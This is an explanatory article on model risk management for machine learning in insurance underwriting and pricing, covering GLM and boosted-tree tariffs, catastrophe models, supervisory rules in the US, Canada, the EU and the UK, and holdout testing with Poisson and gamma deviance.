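# Model risk management for machine learning in insurance underwriting and pricing

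## How insurers price risk, and what model risk means

An insurer accepts a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. It must set the premium before it knows what the policy will cost, so it estimates that cost, largely with models. Some models help with underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Others set prices. For common events such as car accidents, insurers fit regressions, and sometimes machine learning methods, to records of past claims. For hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires, which are rare and can affect thousands of customers at once, they use computer simulations of the disasters. An error in any of these models can leave an insurer without enough money to pay claims, or leave some customers paying for the losses of others. Model risk management is the work of finding such errors and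 limiting the damage.

### The technical price

Pricing starts from the technical price, which is the expected claims cost of a policy plus expenses and a margin for risk. Insurers then make commercial adjustments, such as a discount to win customers from a competitor. Actuaries usually split the expected claims cost into frequency, the expected number of claims per year, and severity, the average cost of a claim. If a driver has on average 0.1 claims a year and the average claim costs 1,500 euros, the expected claims cost is 0.1 × 1,500 = 150 euros. Adding 35 euros for expenses and a margin of 15 euros gives a technical price of 200 euros. Multiplying frequency by severity assumes that how often a customer claims is unrelated to how large the claims are, which is not always true.

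Actuaries model claim frequency and claim severity separately because the data differ. Every policyholder provides data on frequency, even in a year without a claim, but only the minority who claim provide data on severity, and their claims range from trivial to very large.

The standard pricing tool is the generalized linear model (GLM), a regression in which each rating factor multiplies the expected claims cost. For frequency the formula is

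ln(expected claims per year) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

where each z equals 1 if the policyholder has a certain characteristic and 0 otherwise. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product, so a characteristic with coefficient β multiplies the expected number of claims by e^β. The insurer can print the multipliers and price any customer by hand. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, built such a model from the 1997 records of 163,212 motor policyholders of a Belgian insurer. These are some of its frequency factors:

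| Characteristic | Coefficient | Effect on expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base profile | −2.19 | 0.112 claims a year |
| Diesel car rather than petrol | 0.18 | × 1.20 |
| Driver aged 18 to 25 rather than 35 to 49 | 0.32 | × 1.38 |
| Driver aged 62 to 72 rather than 35 to 49 | −0.25 | × 0.78 |
| Worst band of past claims rather than the best | 0.75 | × 2.12 |
| Home in the riskiest group of municipalities rather than a middling one | 0.36 | × 1.43 |

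In the matching severity model, the average claim for the base profile is about 1,495 euros. A driver in the late forties with an eight-year-old petrol car of medium power and a clean history therefore has an expected claims cost of 0.112 × 1,495, or about 167 euros a year. For the same driver with a diesel car and the worst claims history, the expected cost is 167 × 1.20 × 2.12, or about 424 euros a year.

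A gradient-boosted tree model starts with one prediction for everybody, roughly the portfolio average. The algorithm then calculates the prediction error for each record and fits a small decision tree to the errors. The tree sorts policyholders into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits (driver under 26 or not, car above a certain power or not) and gives each group one correction. The algorithm adds a small fraction of the correction, 1% in the Belgian study, and repeats the procedure on the remaining errors. The frequency models of Henckaerts and colleagues used between 1,400 and 2,700 trees, each three to five splits deep.

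Depth matters because a split lower down in a tree applies only to the customers in its branch. A tree can therefore capture an interaction between variables, for example by raising the price of a powerful car for young drivers but hardly at all for older ones. In a GLM, the modeller has to add each interaction to the formula, whereas boosting finds interactions automatically. In the Belgian data, the boosted model reproduced the well-known interaction of age and power. It also showed a bump in claims for young drivers of cars between five and fifteen years old, perhaps because many of them had bought a first car second-hand. For severity, boosting did best in five of six runs with trees of a single split, which cannot express interactions. The claim sizes apparently held too little information to support deeper trees.

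A model made of many decision trees doesn't produce a readable table of factors. An insurer could print all the trees, but Henckaerts and colleagues judge that a supervisor (the public authority that oversees insurers) would learn very little from them. Analysts instead study how the model's predictions change with its inputs. To make a partial dependence plot, for example, they vary one input, such as the driver's age, and average the predictions over all customers. This average can hide opposite effects. If a factor raises the price for half the customers and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the plot is flat.

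### What a bad price costs

Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected claims of 150 euros a year and the other half 450. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, 300. With 1,000 customers, it collects 300,000 euros and pays out 300,000 in claims, so it breaks even before expenses. If a rival with a better model offers the first group a premium just above 150, those 500 customers leave. The first insurer then loses 150 euros on each of the 500 who stay, or 75,000 euros a year. It would still lose money if it raised the price to 400, because all the remaining customers have expected claims of 450. Insurers call this adverse selection, and an insurer that charges an average price is exposed to it whenever a competitor can sort the customers better.

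The example assumes that customers shop around and that the law lets the rival use whatever distinguishes the two groups. If the law bars all insurers from using a factor, no rival can use it to poach customers. European insurers, for instance, have not been allowed to price by sex since December 2012.

The Belgian data show a milder version of the problem in the example. The GLM predicted 26.36 million euros in total claims and the boosted trees 26.14 million, both within about 1% of the actual 26.46 million. Yet the two prices differed by more than 12% for half of the policyholders, and around the age of 75 the boosted price was on average 30% lower. Using a standard formula, Henckaerts and colleagues estimate that an insurer with GLM prices could earn an average profit of around 3.3% by using the boosted prices to decide which policies to keep. This figure averages over every possible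 cut-off for dropping policies, comes from a single old portfolio, and ignores how customers would react, so it is more reliable as a sign that the insurer would gain than as a measure of how much. The reverse comparison, using the GLM to check the boosted prices, also found some errors, though fewer.

### Catastrophe models

Past claims are a poor guide to disasters. Before the 1990s insurers mostly averaged their historical losses. Then Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and cost them 20 billion dollars, and several became insolvent, as NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* recounts (the NAIC, or National Association of Insurance Commissioners, is the association of US state supervisors). The industry turned to catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters, the damage they do to insured property and the claims that follow. Moody's, which sells such models, divides them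 into four modules:

1. The event module generates a large catalogue of simulated events, each with a size, a place and a yearly probability. For hurricanes the catalogue also gives each storm a track.
2. The hazard module works out the local intensity of each event, such as the wind speed or flood depth at every insured address.
3. The vulnerability module converts intensity into damage with equations called damage functions, which depend on the construction, age and height of the building.
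4. The financial module applies the policy terms, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) and the limit on what the insurer pays.

Suppose, for example, that a wooden house is insured for 300,000 dollars. A simulated hurricane passes nearby, and the model estimates a wind speed of 120 miles an hour at the address. If the damage function for such houses gives an average loss of 20% at that speed, the loss is 60,000 dollars, and the insurer pays 54,000 after a deductible of 6,000. The computer repeats this for every house and event and adds up the payments for each simulated year.

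The simulation produces two kinds of number. The average annual loss, which goes into the price, is the total loss across all simulated years divided by the number of years. The loss for a given return period measures how bad a bad year could be, and it guides how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. For example, over 10,000 simulated years an insurer might lose nothing in 9,700 years, $50 million in each of 200 years, $200 million in each of 90 and $1 billion in each of 10. The losses total $38 billion, so the average annual loss is $3.8 million. The loss is $200 million or more in 100 of the 10,000 years, or 1%, so the 1-in-100 loss is $200 million. The 1-in-1,000 loss is $1 billion. The ten worst years account for more than a quarter of the average annual loss, so even the price depends on events that may have no precedent.

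A return period is the inverse of a yearly probability, so a loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Such a loss can occur two years in a row, and the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%. Modellers also have to specify whether they mean the loss from the largest single event in a year or the total from all events. The record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 drew attention to the yearly total.

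### Model risk and how firms manage it

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which oversees banks and insurers, defines it more narrowly as the risk of adverse financial impact from the design, development, deployment or use of a model. That definition emphasizes the firm's own losses, but a bad model also harms a customer who pays too much for years, even if the insurer profits.

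A model can go wrong through its data, its specification or its implementation. The data may be faulty or incomplete. When an insurer does not know how a house is built, a catastrophe model fills the gap with a typical value for the area, which makes the result more uncertain. The specification, or chosen form of the model, may be wrong. One of the Belgian study's comparison models used smooth curves, and it broke down on claims for cars up to 37 years old because it had been fitted only to cars aged 32 or younger. A sound formula can also be implemented incorrectly, for instance if a programmer feeds monthly premiums into a field meant for yearly ones.

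Misuse is a separate problem. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US agencies wrote for banks in April 2026, warns that an accurate model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it. For example, an insurer might price delivery vans with a model fitted to private cars. Finally, a model that was right when the insurer fitted it gradually becomes wrong as conditions change, such as when repair costs rise or builders follow new codes. This is usually called drift.

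To manage model risk, firms run their models through a cycle that supervisors in several countries now set out in guidelines. The cycle starts with an inventory, which lists the models in use, including those bought from vendors, and names an owner for each. The firm then gives each model a risk rating, which determines how much scrutiny it receives. A boosted-tree model that prices every motor policy ranks high because it is complex and affects many customers and a lot of money, while a small model that forecasts call-centre traffic ranks low.

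People independent of the developers then validate the model, checking that it is sound and fit for its stated use. They examine the data and assumptions, test the predictions and look for uses the model cannot support. An authorized manager or committee then approves the model, rejects it or approves it with conditions. OSFI allows a firm to use a model with known weaknesses if the firm has put safeguards around them or can justify the choice. After launch, the firm monitors the model against thresholds set in advance and reviews it again if it breaches one. When the firm retires the model, it often keeps a copy for a while as a benchmark or fallback.

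### Long records, short records and deep uncertainty

Much of this cycle relies on comparing predictions with outcomes, and insurers have very different amounts of outcome data. The Belgian portfolio held 163,212 policyholders at one company in one year. Ten such years would give more than 1.6 million records, and an error in the price of insuring diesel cars would show up quickly.

Extreme hurricanes are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate. *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, covers 1851 to 1970 and 1983 to 2023, and NOAA's *North Atlantic Hurricane Basin (1851-2025)* fills the gaps. Together they show 33 or 34 landfalls on the continental United States in the two strongest categories, 4 and 5, in 175 years (the lists disagree about 2017). Only four were Category 5. Even if storms arrived independently and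 at a constant rate, 34 landfalls would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 24 to 47 in such a period, and four would be consistent with anything from one to ten. These counts are for the whole coast, and most individual counties have no such landfall on record.

The record is also uncertain. NOAA warns that it has probably underestimated some early storms that came ashore where few people lived. Its later reanalysis raised Andrew from Category 4 to Category 5 and lowered Audrey, which struck in 1957, from Category 4 to Category 3.

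A situation is deeply uncertain when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. In ordinary risk, the outcome is unknown but the odds are well established, as they nearly are for car accidents. Hurricane losses are some way from ordinary risk towards deep uncertainty. Specialists can reasonably differ over whether to count all 175 years of records or only recent, warmer decades, and over how roofs fail in winds that few instruments have measured. In a primer printed with the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025), the association says that catastrophe models can give significantly different results for the same insured properties, and that many insurers respond by adjusting the output or combining several models. These differences reflect deep uncertainty only to the extent that the available evidence cannot show which model is worse.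 Economists have developed formal rules for setting prices under deep uncertainty.

The NAIC describes flood and wildfire models as less mature than other catastrophe models, so the modelled price of wildfire cover for a house near a forest probably deserves less trust than the price of the same house's hurricane cover. Motor insurers also lack data, on a smaller scale, when they cover a kind of vehicle that has no claims history.

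## What supervisors require of insurers that use machine learning

The cycle of inventory, validation, approval and monitoring comes largely from guidance that US bank supervisors issued in 2011. Supervisors in Canada, Europe and the US states have since written their own versions for insurers. These rules are good evidence of what supervisors think can go wrong, because most requirements are meant to prevent a failure that somebody feared. For example, a supervisor that tells firms to keep a list of their models presumably suspects that some firms have lost track of them. The rules are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen, or of whether firms that comply have fewer of them.

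### The bank guidance

The Federal Reserve and another US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7 on 4 April. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that competent people who are independent of a model's developers should criticize it and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. A junior analyst who finds an error may lack the authority to get it fixed, and a manager whose bonus depends on the model may not want to fix it. SR 11-7 also divided validation into parts that later rules repeat: examining the model's theory and assumptions, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

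The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The agencies that issued it kept effective challenge and the components of validation but ask less of banks. Under the 2011 text, a model was any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory, and banks were expected to review each model at least once a year. The 2026 text covers only complex methods, excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules, and lets banks choose how often to review their models. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

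A footnote in the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The Federal Reserve describes both as new and fast-changing, and tells banks to rely on their general risk management for them. The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as boosted trees. OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, includes generative AI in its guidance. When firms asked how its expectations for generative AI compared with those for traditional models, OSFI replied that its principles do not vary with the algorithm. A language model that summarizes medical reports for a Canadian life underwriter therefore needs a risk rating like any other model.

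### Canada's Guideline E-23

Neither US text was written for insurers, but Canada has extended its bank rules to them. The 2017 edition of Guideline E-23 applied only to deposit-taking institutions. The new edition takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to every financial institution that OSFI supervises, including life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and the Canadian branches of foreign insurers.

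OSFI defines a model as anything that processes input data into results using theory, statistics or judgement. An underwriter's points system can therefore be a model even if a committee chose the scores from experience rather than fitting them to data. Firms that commented on the draft wanted a narrower definition. OSFI kept the broad one but reduced the burden by requiring only models with more than negligible risk to go into the inventory and through the full cycle. Firms must still identify all their models and have a sound process for approving and tracking exemptions.

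For each model in the inventory, the firm records details such as the model's version, reviewer, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. It also records dependencies, meaning the other models that supply its inputs or use its output. If one flood exposure score goes into five pricing models, for example, an error in the score affects all five, and a firm without this record might correct only the model where someone noticed it.

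OSFI separates inherent from residual model risk. Inherent risk is the risk of using the model before any safeguards, given its complexity, its data and how much depends on it. Residual risk is what remains after validation, monitoring and other controls. A boosted-tree motor model has a high inherent risk, but its residual risk may be moderate if the insurer limits how far any premium can move from the old GLM price and checks the results every month. OSFI wants the inherent risk to determine how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine the model and who may approve it. If residual risk determined this, a firm could cite its controls as a reason to relax them. Residual risk is mainly information for senior managers.

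The US Federal Reserve uses "inherent risk" more narrowly than the Canadian supervisor does, to cover only a model's assumptions, complexity and data. It considers the size and purpose of the business that depends on the model separately. A simple formula that prices a million policies could therefore have low inherent risk in the US sense but high inherent risk in the Canadian sense.

E-23 requires a review by people independent of the model's development, who can be the firm's own staff or outsiders. A review is due when a firm develops a model, modifies it, significantly changes its data or finds that it has breached a performance threshold, and also at regular intervals that depend on the risk rating. For the motor model, the reviewers might check whether claims from before a rise in repair costs are still representative, whether the pricing team can explain an individual premium, and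 whether the software libraries used to build the trees are sound. They can also dispute the risk rating. They report their findings and recommend for or against approval. OSFI does not specify a statistical test, a minimum quantity of test data or a pass mark, so two insurers could review the same model very differently and both comply.

Some models re-estimate themselves as data arrive, and firms asked how they could approve every modification. OSFI told them to set their own criteria for a material change. An insurer might decide, for instance, to review a model once the average price for any age group has moved by 5%. It would have to measure the change from the last review, because a price that rises by 1% a month passes that threshold after five months without ever moving 5% in a single month.

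Firms also wanted the rules on deployment to apply only to models in continuous use, because many models run once or occasionally. OSFI refused, warning that a model used outside the firm's controlled systems may be riskier than expected because it lacks their safeguards. Pricing actuaries often do one-off analyses, for example to choose next year's discounts.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, classifies as high-risk any AI system used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include motor or home insurance, even if an insurer uses the same type of model there. The provider of a high-risk system, which may be the insurer itself, must manage the system's risks, govern its data, document it, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For life and health insurance systems, the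 provider carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check against these requirements, without an outside body. An insurer that uses such a system must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Act as published in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

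For most other uses, the relevant text is EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, coordinates the national supervisors and addressed the Opinion to them. The Opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new duties. Under it, an insurer should first assess how much harm an AI system could do, then choose proportionate measures. The criteria include the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy and whether the insurance is legally compulsory. Motor liability insurance is compulsory throughout the EU, so a motor pricing model meets the last criterion, although the AI Act does not list it.

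The Opinion uses the AI Act's definition of AI. The Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude some long-established statistical methods, and mention linear and logistic regression, which are close relatives of the GLM. A GLM tariff may therefore fall outside the Opinion while a boosted tariff falls inside. However, EIOPA points out that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

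EIOPA's main concern is that insurers can explain their systems. It wants them to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of how a system works, and to tell customers who ask, in plain language, how it influenced a decision that materially affects them. One way to meet this expectation is to use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, for example by fitting boosted trees to find interactions that a GLM lacks and adding the best of them to the GLM. When a system that reads images or text cannot be fully explained and has no suitable alternative, EIOPA accepts compensating measures such as closer human oversight. It does not explain how the people overseeing such a system would recognize a wrong result without knowing why the system reached it.

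Annex I of the Opinion contains an example of the records an insurer could keep for a higher-risk system. It has eleven entries. Applied to a boosted-tree motor tariff, they would include:

- the business reason for using AI, which later helps a reviewer to notice misuse;
- the way staff selected, collected and labelled the claims data, and how they looked for bias in it;
- the construction of each engineered variable, such as a score for driving experience, and the intention behind it;
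- the reasons for choosing boosting over other algorithms, with exact references to the software libraries;
- the code and, for high-impact uses, the training data, the settings and the random seeds;
- the measures of performance, the level the insurer considers satisfactory and the timing of reviews;
- the defences against outsiders who try to manipulate the data or the algorithm.

Boosting programs often draw a random sample of records for each tree, and the seed is the number that starts the random draw. An auditor who reruns the code without the seed gets slightly different trees and premiums, and cannot tell whether the differences come from chance or from an undocumented change.

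EIOPA took the examples in the annex from a stakeholder group's 2021 report and presents them only as illustrations. They would suit a fraud detection model as well as a pricing model. They do not mention how to adjust for policies in force for only part of a year, how to treat very large claims, or how the commercial team turns the technical price into the premium a customer pays. Burning Cost (2026), a British blog on insurance pricing, is therefore generous when it calls the annex the closest any regulator has come to a worked example of documentation for non-life pricing models.

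Capital is the main exception to this reliance on firms' own judgement. Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. The insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula, or with its own model if the supervisor approves it first. The supervisor has six months from a complete application to decide. The model has to meet these standards:

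- **Use.** The insurer must show that it relies on the model in managing risk and allocating capital. A firm that ignored its model in daily business would have little reason to correct it.
- **Statistical quality.** The methods must rest on sound actuarial techniques and realistic assumptions, and the data must be accurate, complete and appropriate.
- **Calibration.** The resulting capital must protect policyholders as well as the 1-in-200 standard does.
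- **Profit and loss attribution.** At least once a year, the insurer must trace its actual profits and losses to their causes and show how the model's categories of risk explain them.
- **Validation.** The insurer must regularly compare the model's results with experience and test how much they change when key assumptions change.
- **Documentation.** The records must include the circumstances in which the model does not work effectively.

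The attribution standard gives the supervisor evidence every year, which the capital figure cannot do. If a model's estimate of the 1-in-200 loss is correct, the chance of ten years without such a loss is 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. If the true chance of that loss is 1 in 50 a year, the insurer holds far too little capital, but the chance of ten years without the loss is still 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Ten years without the loss therefore hardly help the supervisor tell the two cases apart. The supervisor can learn more if the insurer loses money every year on a risk that is minor according to its model.

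These standards apply to the capital model. Insurers do not need such approval for the tariff, even when they use the same catastrophe model to estimate both the average annual loss for the price and the extreme loss for the capital calculation.

### The US states and the United Kingdom

In the United States, each state supervises insurers, and the NAIC writes texts that states may adopt, including its Model Bulletin on AI of 4 December 2023. Alaska, New Hampshire and Connecticut were the first three states to adopt the bulletin, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for AI systems that make or support decisions such as underwriting, pricing and claims. The program should cover governance, data, testing for errors, bias and drift, and the use of systems from outside firms. The bulletin adds no new law but restates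 that existing bans on unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices apply to decisions made with AI. It also lists the documents an examiner may request. A 2021 Colorado law goes further by requiring insurers to test external data and algorithms for unfair discrimination.

The NAIC scales controls to the potential harm to consumers, whereas OSFI starts from the harm to the firm. A pricing error that overcharges elderly drivers and raises profits is clearly serious under the NAIC's approach. OSFI would account for it less directly, through customer impacts and regulatory risk, which are among the factors it includes in a risk rating.

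To help examiners apply the bulletin, the NAIC has been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The 2025 draft, which went by the name of AI Systems Evaluation Tool, had four exhibits:

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports | What an examiner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses, and for which operations | Where AI affects customers or finances most |
| B | Its governance and risk assessment, as a narrative or a checklist | Whether anybody is responsible for the systems |
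| C | Details of its high-risk models | How the insurer tests and supervises the models that matter most |
| D | The types and sources of data in its AI systems | Whether outside data enter decisions, and from whom |

The exhibits direct the examiner to the few systems that deserve a close look, but they depend on honest and competent answers. An insurer that does not recognize a vendor's scoring tool as AI will leave it out of Exhibit A, and the examiner will not know to ask about it. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening its evaluation pilot.

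Connecticut's version of the bulletin, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), replaced a 2022 notice on big data. According to Law360's *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, the notice had required insurers to certify their use of data, and the bulletin replaced that certificate with one about AI. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the state proposed requiring insurers to keep testing their systems and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. The second requirement makes sense only for software that can take actions, such as paying a claim or cancelling a policy, and not for a GLM that only calculates prices. California is at an earlier stage. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop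 Planned* reported in November 2026 that the state's insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI.

Britain has detailed guidance on model risk for banks but, as of early 2026, no equivalent for insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises both, issued its principles for banks, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks that calculate capital with their own approved models. The PRA asks these banks to identify and classify their models, govern them, develop them carefully, validate them independently and limit the harm from known weaknesses. British insurers need the PRA's approval for their own capital models, under rules inherited from Solvency II, but no equivalent of SS1/23 covers their pricing models.

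Burning Cost argues that British pricing teams should follow EIOPA's Opinion anyway, since most of the large ones belong to EU groups that will apply a single standard. The argument fits AXA and Allianz, whose parents are French and German, but it fits others on the blog's list less well. Aviva is British, Zurich is Swiss, and RSA belongs to the Canadian group Intact, for which E-23 may matter more. Still, a group with any EU subsidiary may find it cheaper to apply one standard than two.

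### Who validates and who approves

| Rule | Models covered | Who validates | Supervisor's approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | Complex quantitative models, without generative or agentic AI | Objective experts, inside or outside the bank | No |
| Canada's E-23 | All models with more than negligible risk | Reviewers independent of development | No |
| EU AI Act | AI for pricing and risk assessment in individual life and health insurance | The system's provider | No |
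| EIOPA's Opinion | Most other AI in insurance | The insurer decides, with roles for its audit, compliance and actuarial staff | No |
| Solvency II | An insurer's own capital model | Independent validators, then the supervisor | Yes |
| NAIC Model Bulletin | AI that makes or supports insurance decisions | The insurer, under its written program | No |
| UK's SS1/23 | Models at certain banks | Independent validators | No |

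The table leaves out an important control, the rate filing, which is the set of documents an insurer submits to justify its prices. Many US states require one, and some do not let the insurer charge the new prices until the state approves them. California has required this approval for motor and home insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Its officials review the prices and may examine the model behind them.

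Most of these rules require some internal check before a model is first used, even when the supervisor doesn't have to approve it, but they allow exceptions. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits and closer monitoring in the meantime. OSFI lets firms adopt a policy that allows limited and specific uses of a model before validation ends. For example, an insurer might apply an unvalidated model to new customers in one province. Such exceptions are reasonable, but a firm under pressure from competitors can often describe its need as urgent.

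### Vendor models

Many insurers license models whose internals the vendor keeps secret, and firms and supervisors have argued most about these models. In their comments on E-23, firms asked for a grace period so that they could validate a vendor's updates after deployment. They also proposed lighter development requirements for vendor models in exchange for stricter review. OSFI declined both requests. When firms asked what to do about vendors who refuse to share documentation, OSFI made no accommodation and answered that each institution must make sure it gets what it needs. Firms also raised the case of vendor products that contain another company's model, such as a claims tool built on a third party's language model. OSFI wants the insurer's review to include these feeder models.

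Other authorities also hold users responsible for models they get from vendors. The Solvency II Directive gives no exemption for third-party models or data. The NAIC asks insurers to seek contracts that give them audit rights and require vendors to cooperate when a supervisor has questions. EIOPA recognizes that intellectual property rights can block access to a vendor's model, and suggests contract clauses, external audits and the insurer's own tests. The Federal Reserve wants banks to compare a vendor model's results with actual outcomes, and to document and justify any customization.

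An insurer can test a vendor's model without access to the code. It can run its own past policies through the model and compare the predictions with the claims it paid, or change one input at a time and see whether the output changes sensibly. This may be enough for motor claims, but the insurer has no claims to compare for a 1-in-200 hurricane, so what it can learn depends largely on what the vendor discloses. A small insurer has little power to demand more from a vendor that also serves its biggest competitors. A state can demand disclosure on behalf of all insurers, as Florida does when its experts examine hurricane models.

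### Uncertain outputs

All these authorities accept that a model can pass validation and still be wrong. OSFI writes that some uncertainty remains after every control, and that an insurer can respond by restricting the model's use, making its assumptions more conservative, holding extra capital or preparing a fallback. The Federal Reserve suggests that users supplement a model's output with other analyses, and mentions overlays, which are manual adjustments to that output. The PRA's principles for banks also cover overlays. EIOPA wants insurers to document and address the limits of their data.

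E-23 leaves open how an insurer should set a price when its models disagree. Suppose two catastrophe models put the expected yearly loss of a coastal house at 1,000 and 1,600 dollars, and the evidence does not favour either. An insurer could charge the average, the higher figure, or the lower figure with more capital behind it, and defend any of these as proportionate. OSFI does not ask for a range alongside the estimate or set a size for the safety margin. This freedom is useful in motor pricing, where claims soon reveal a bad choice. For rare disasters, where the data may not settle the question, an insurer's appetite for risk or its wish to win customers can determine the price.

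### The case for principles and the case for prior approval

OSFI wrote principles because methods change faster than rules. It stresses in its *Backgrounder* that the guideline applies to every type of model and prohibits no modelling approach. A detailed rulebook written in 2011 would have described GLMs, and insurers would have had to wait for an amendment before using boosted trees.

The number of models is another reason not to require supervisors to approve each one. Firms told OSFI that some of them have hundreds of models and that validating all of them would be onerous. If a supervisor oversaw 150 insurers with 200 models each, and each review took two people one week, the first round would take 60,000 person-weeks, or more than a thousand years of one person's work. By the end, insurers would have replaced many of the models. A motor tariff that waits six months for approval may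 also be out of date before it is used if repair costs are rising.

Insurers have objected even to principles. Firms asked OSFI for three years to prepare instead of the twelve months in its draft, and OSFI settled on what it describes as an 18-month transition. Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, argued in its response to EIOPA's draft Opinion that new obligations would add nothing to consumer protection and could severely hamper innovation. It also doubted EIOPA's assurance that the Opinion created no new requirements. In the final text, EIOPA repeated the assurance and added that the Opinion leaves the scope of existing insurance law unchanged. Insurance Europe's doubt was reasonable, since a supervisor who reads the Opinion will probably ask for what it lists, whatever its legal status. Insurance Europe also claimed that insurers' existing governance is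 sufficient, but an industry would be likely to claim this whether or not it were true.

The argument for prior approval is that insurers have too little incentive to find some errors themselves. An insurer's validators may be independent of the developers, but the insurer pays both and bears only some of the losses from an error. It has good reason to look for errors that lose it money, but less reason to look for those that overcharge loyal customers, who cannot see the model and will rarely discover the problem themselves. If an error leaves the insurer with too little capital and it fails, policyholders or the public bear the losses, and a review after the fact comes too late to prevent this. A supervisor can also compare firms. Solvency II lets it require an insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio, which can reveal that the model estimates far lower losses than other insurers'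 models do.

Besides causing delay, an approval requirement may lead an insurer to put off a needed correction to avoid another application. Solvency II reduces this problem by requiring fresh approval only for major changes, as defined in a policy that the supervisor has approved. This is much like the threshold OSFI asks firms to set for self-learning models. Approval can also push insurers towards the few models that have already passed, so that one undetected error affects many insurers at once.

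These arguments support prior approval for capital and catastrophe models, which are few, change slowly and contain errors that could bankrupt an insurer. For the many pricing models that insurers refit every year, they support principles backed by examinations. Neither OSFI's replies nor EIOPA's Opinion includes data on whether insurers make fewer costly errors under one system than the other. EIOPA plans to review national supervisors' use of its Opinion in August 2027, two years after publishing it and three months after E-23 takes effect.

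## Testing pricing and underwriting models on data

Supervisors require insurers to validate their models but mostly let insurers choose the tests. Actuaries use a fairly standard set for pricing models. They keep the records of some past policies, called the holdout data, out of model fitting, then compare the claims the model predicts for those policies with the claims customers actually made. Each test can detect only some errors, so a model can pass several tests and still produce the wrong price for many customers.

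### Splitting the data by time

Modellers usually divide their records into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the number of trees, and save the holdout data for a final test. A boosted model with thousands of trees can partly memorize the claims in its training data, so its results on that data overstate its accuracy on new customers.

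Assigning policies to the three parts at random is simplest, but splitting them by time gives a harder and more realistic test. An insurer might fit a model to policies from 2021 to 2023, choose the settings on 2024 and test on 2025, because it will use the model to price future policies. A random split can put the same driver's 2022 and 2023 records in different parts, and a flexible model may then recognize the driver from the combination of postcode, age and car. It also spreads any change between years evenly over the parts, so the test doesn't show how the change affects the model.

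A decision tree's prediction stays flat outside the range of its training data. If repair costs rise by 5% a year and the calendar year is one of the inputs, a boosted tree model prices next year's repairs at this year's level. The resulting shortfall of about 5% shows up in a time split but not in a random split.

A drawback of splitting by time is that the most recent claims are incomplete, because some customers report late and injury claims can take years to settle. The actuary has to estimate the missing claims, and any error in that estimate affects the test results. A single test year can also be unusual. *A Posteriori Risk Classification and Ratemaking with Random Effects* (2022) describes a test on insurance data from 2019, a year with slightly fewer claims than before and a different spread of claim sizes. All the candidate models performed about equally well, and two new, more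 elaborate ones did not beat the classical ones. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from the changed year and how much from the small number of claims.

### Deviance

The usual measure of accuracy for claim frequency is the Poisson deviance, named after the standard probability distribution for counts of rare events. For a policy with N claims during e years of cover and a predicted frequency of λ claims a year, it is

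D = 2 × [N ln(N / eλ) − N + eλ]

where the first term is zero if N is zero. The validator adds up D over the holdout policies and divides by the total years of cover. Lower is better. Squared error is less suitable because it ignores the fact that claim counts vary more among high-risk drivers than among low-risk ones. For claim sizes, actuaries often use the gamma deviance, 2 × [(y − m)/m − ln(y/m)], where y is the actual claim and m the prediction. It depends on the ratio of the two, so predicting 500 euros for a claim of 1,000 counts as much as predicting 5,000 for a claim of 10,000.

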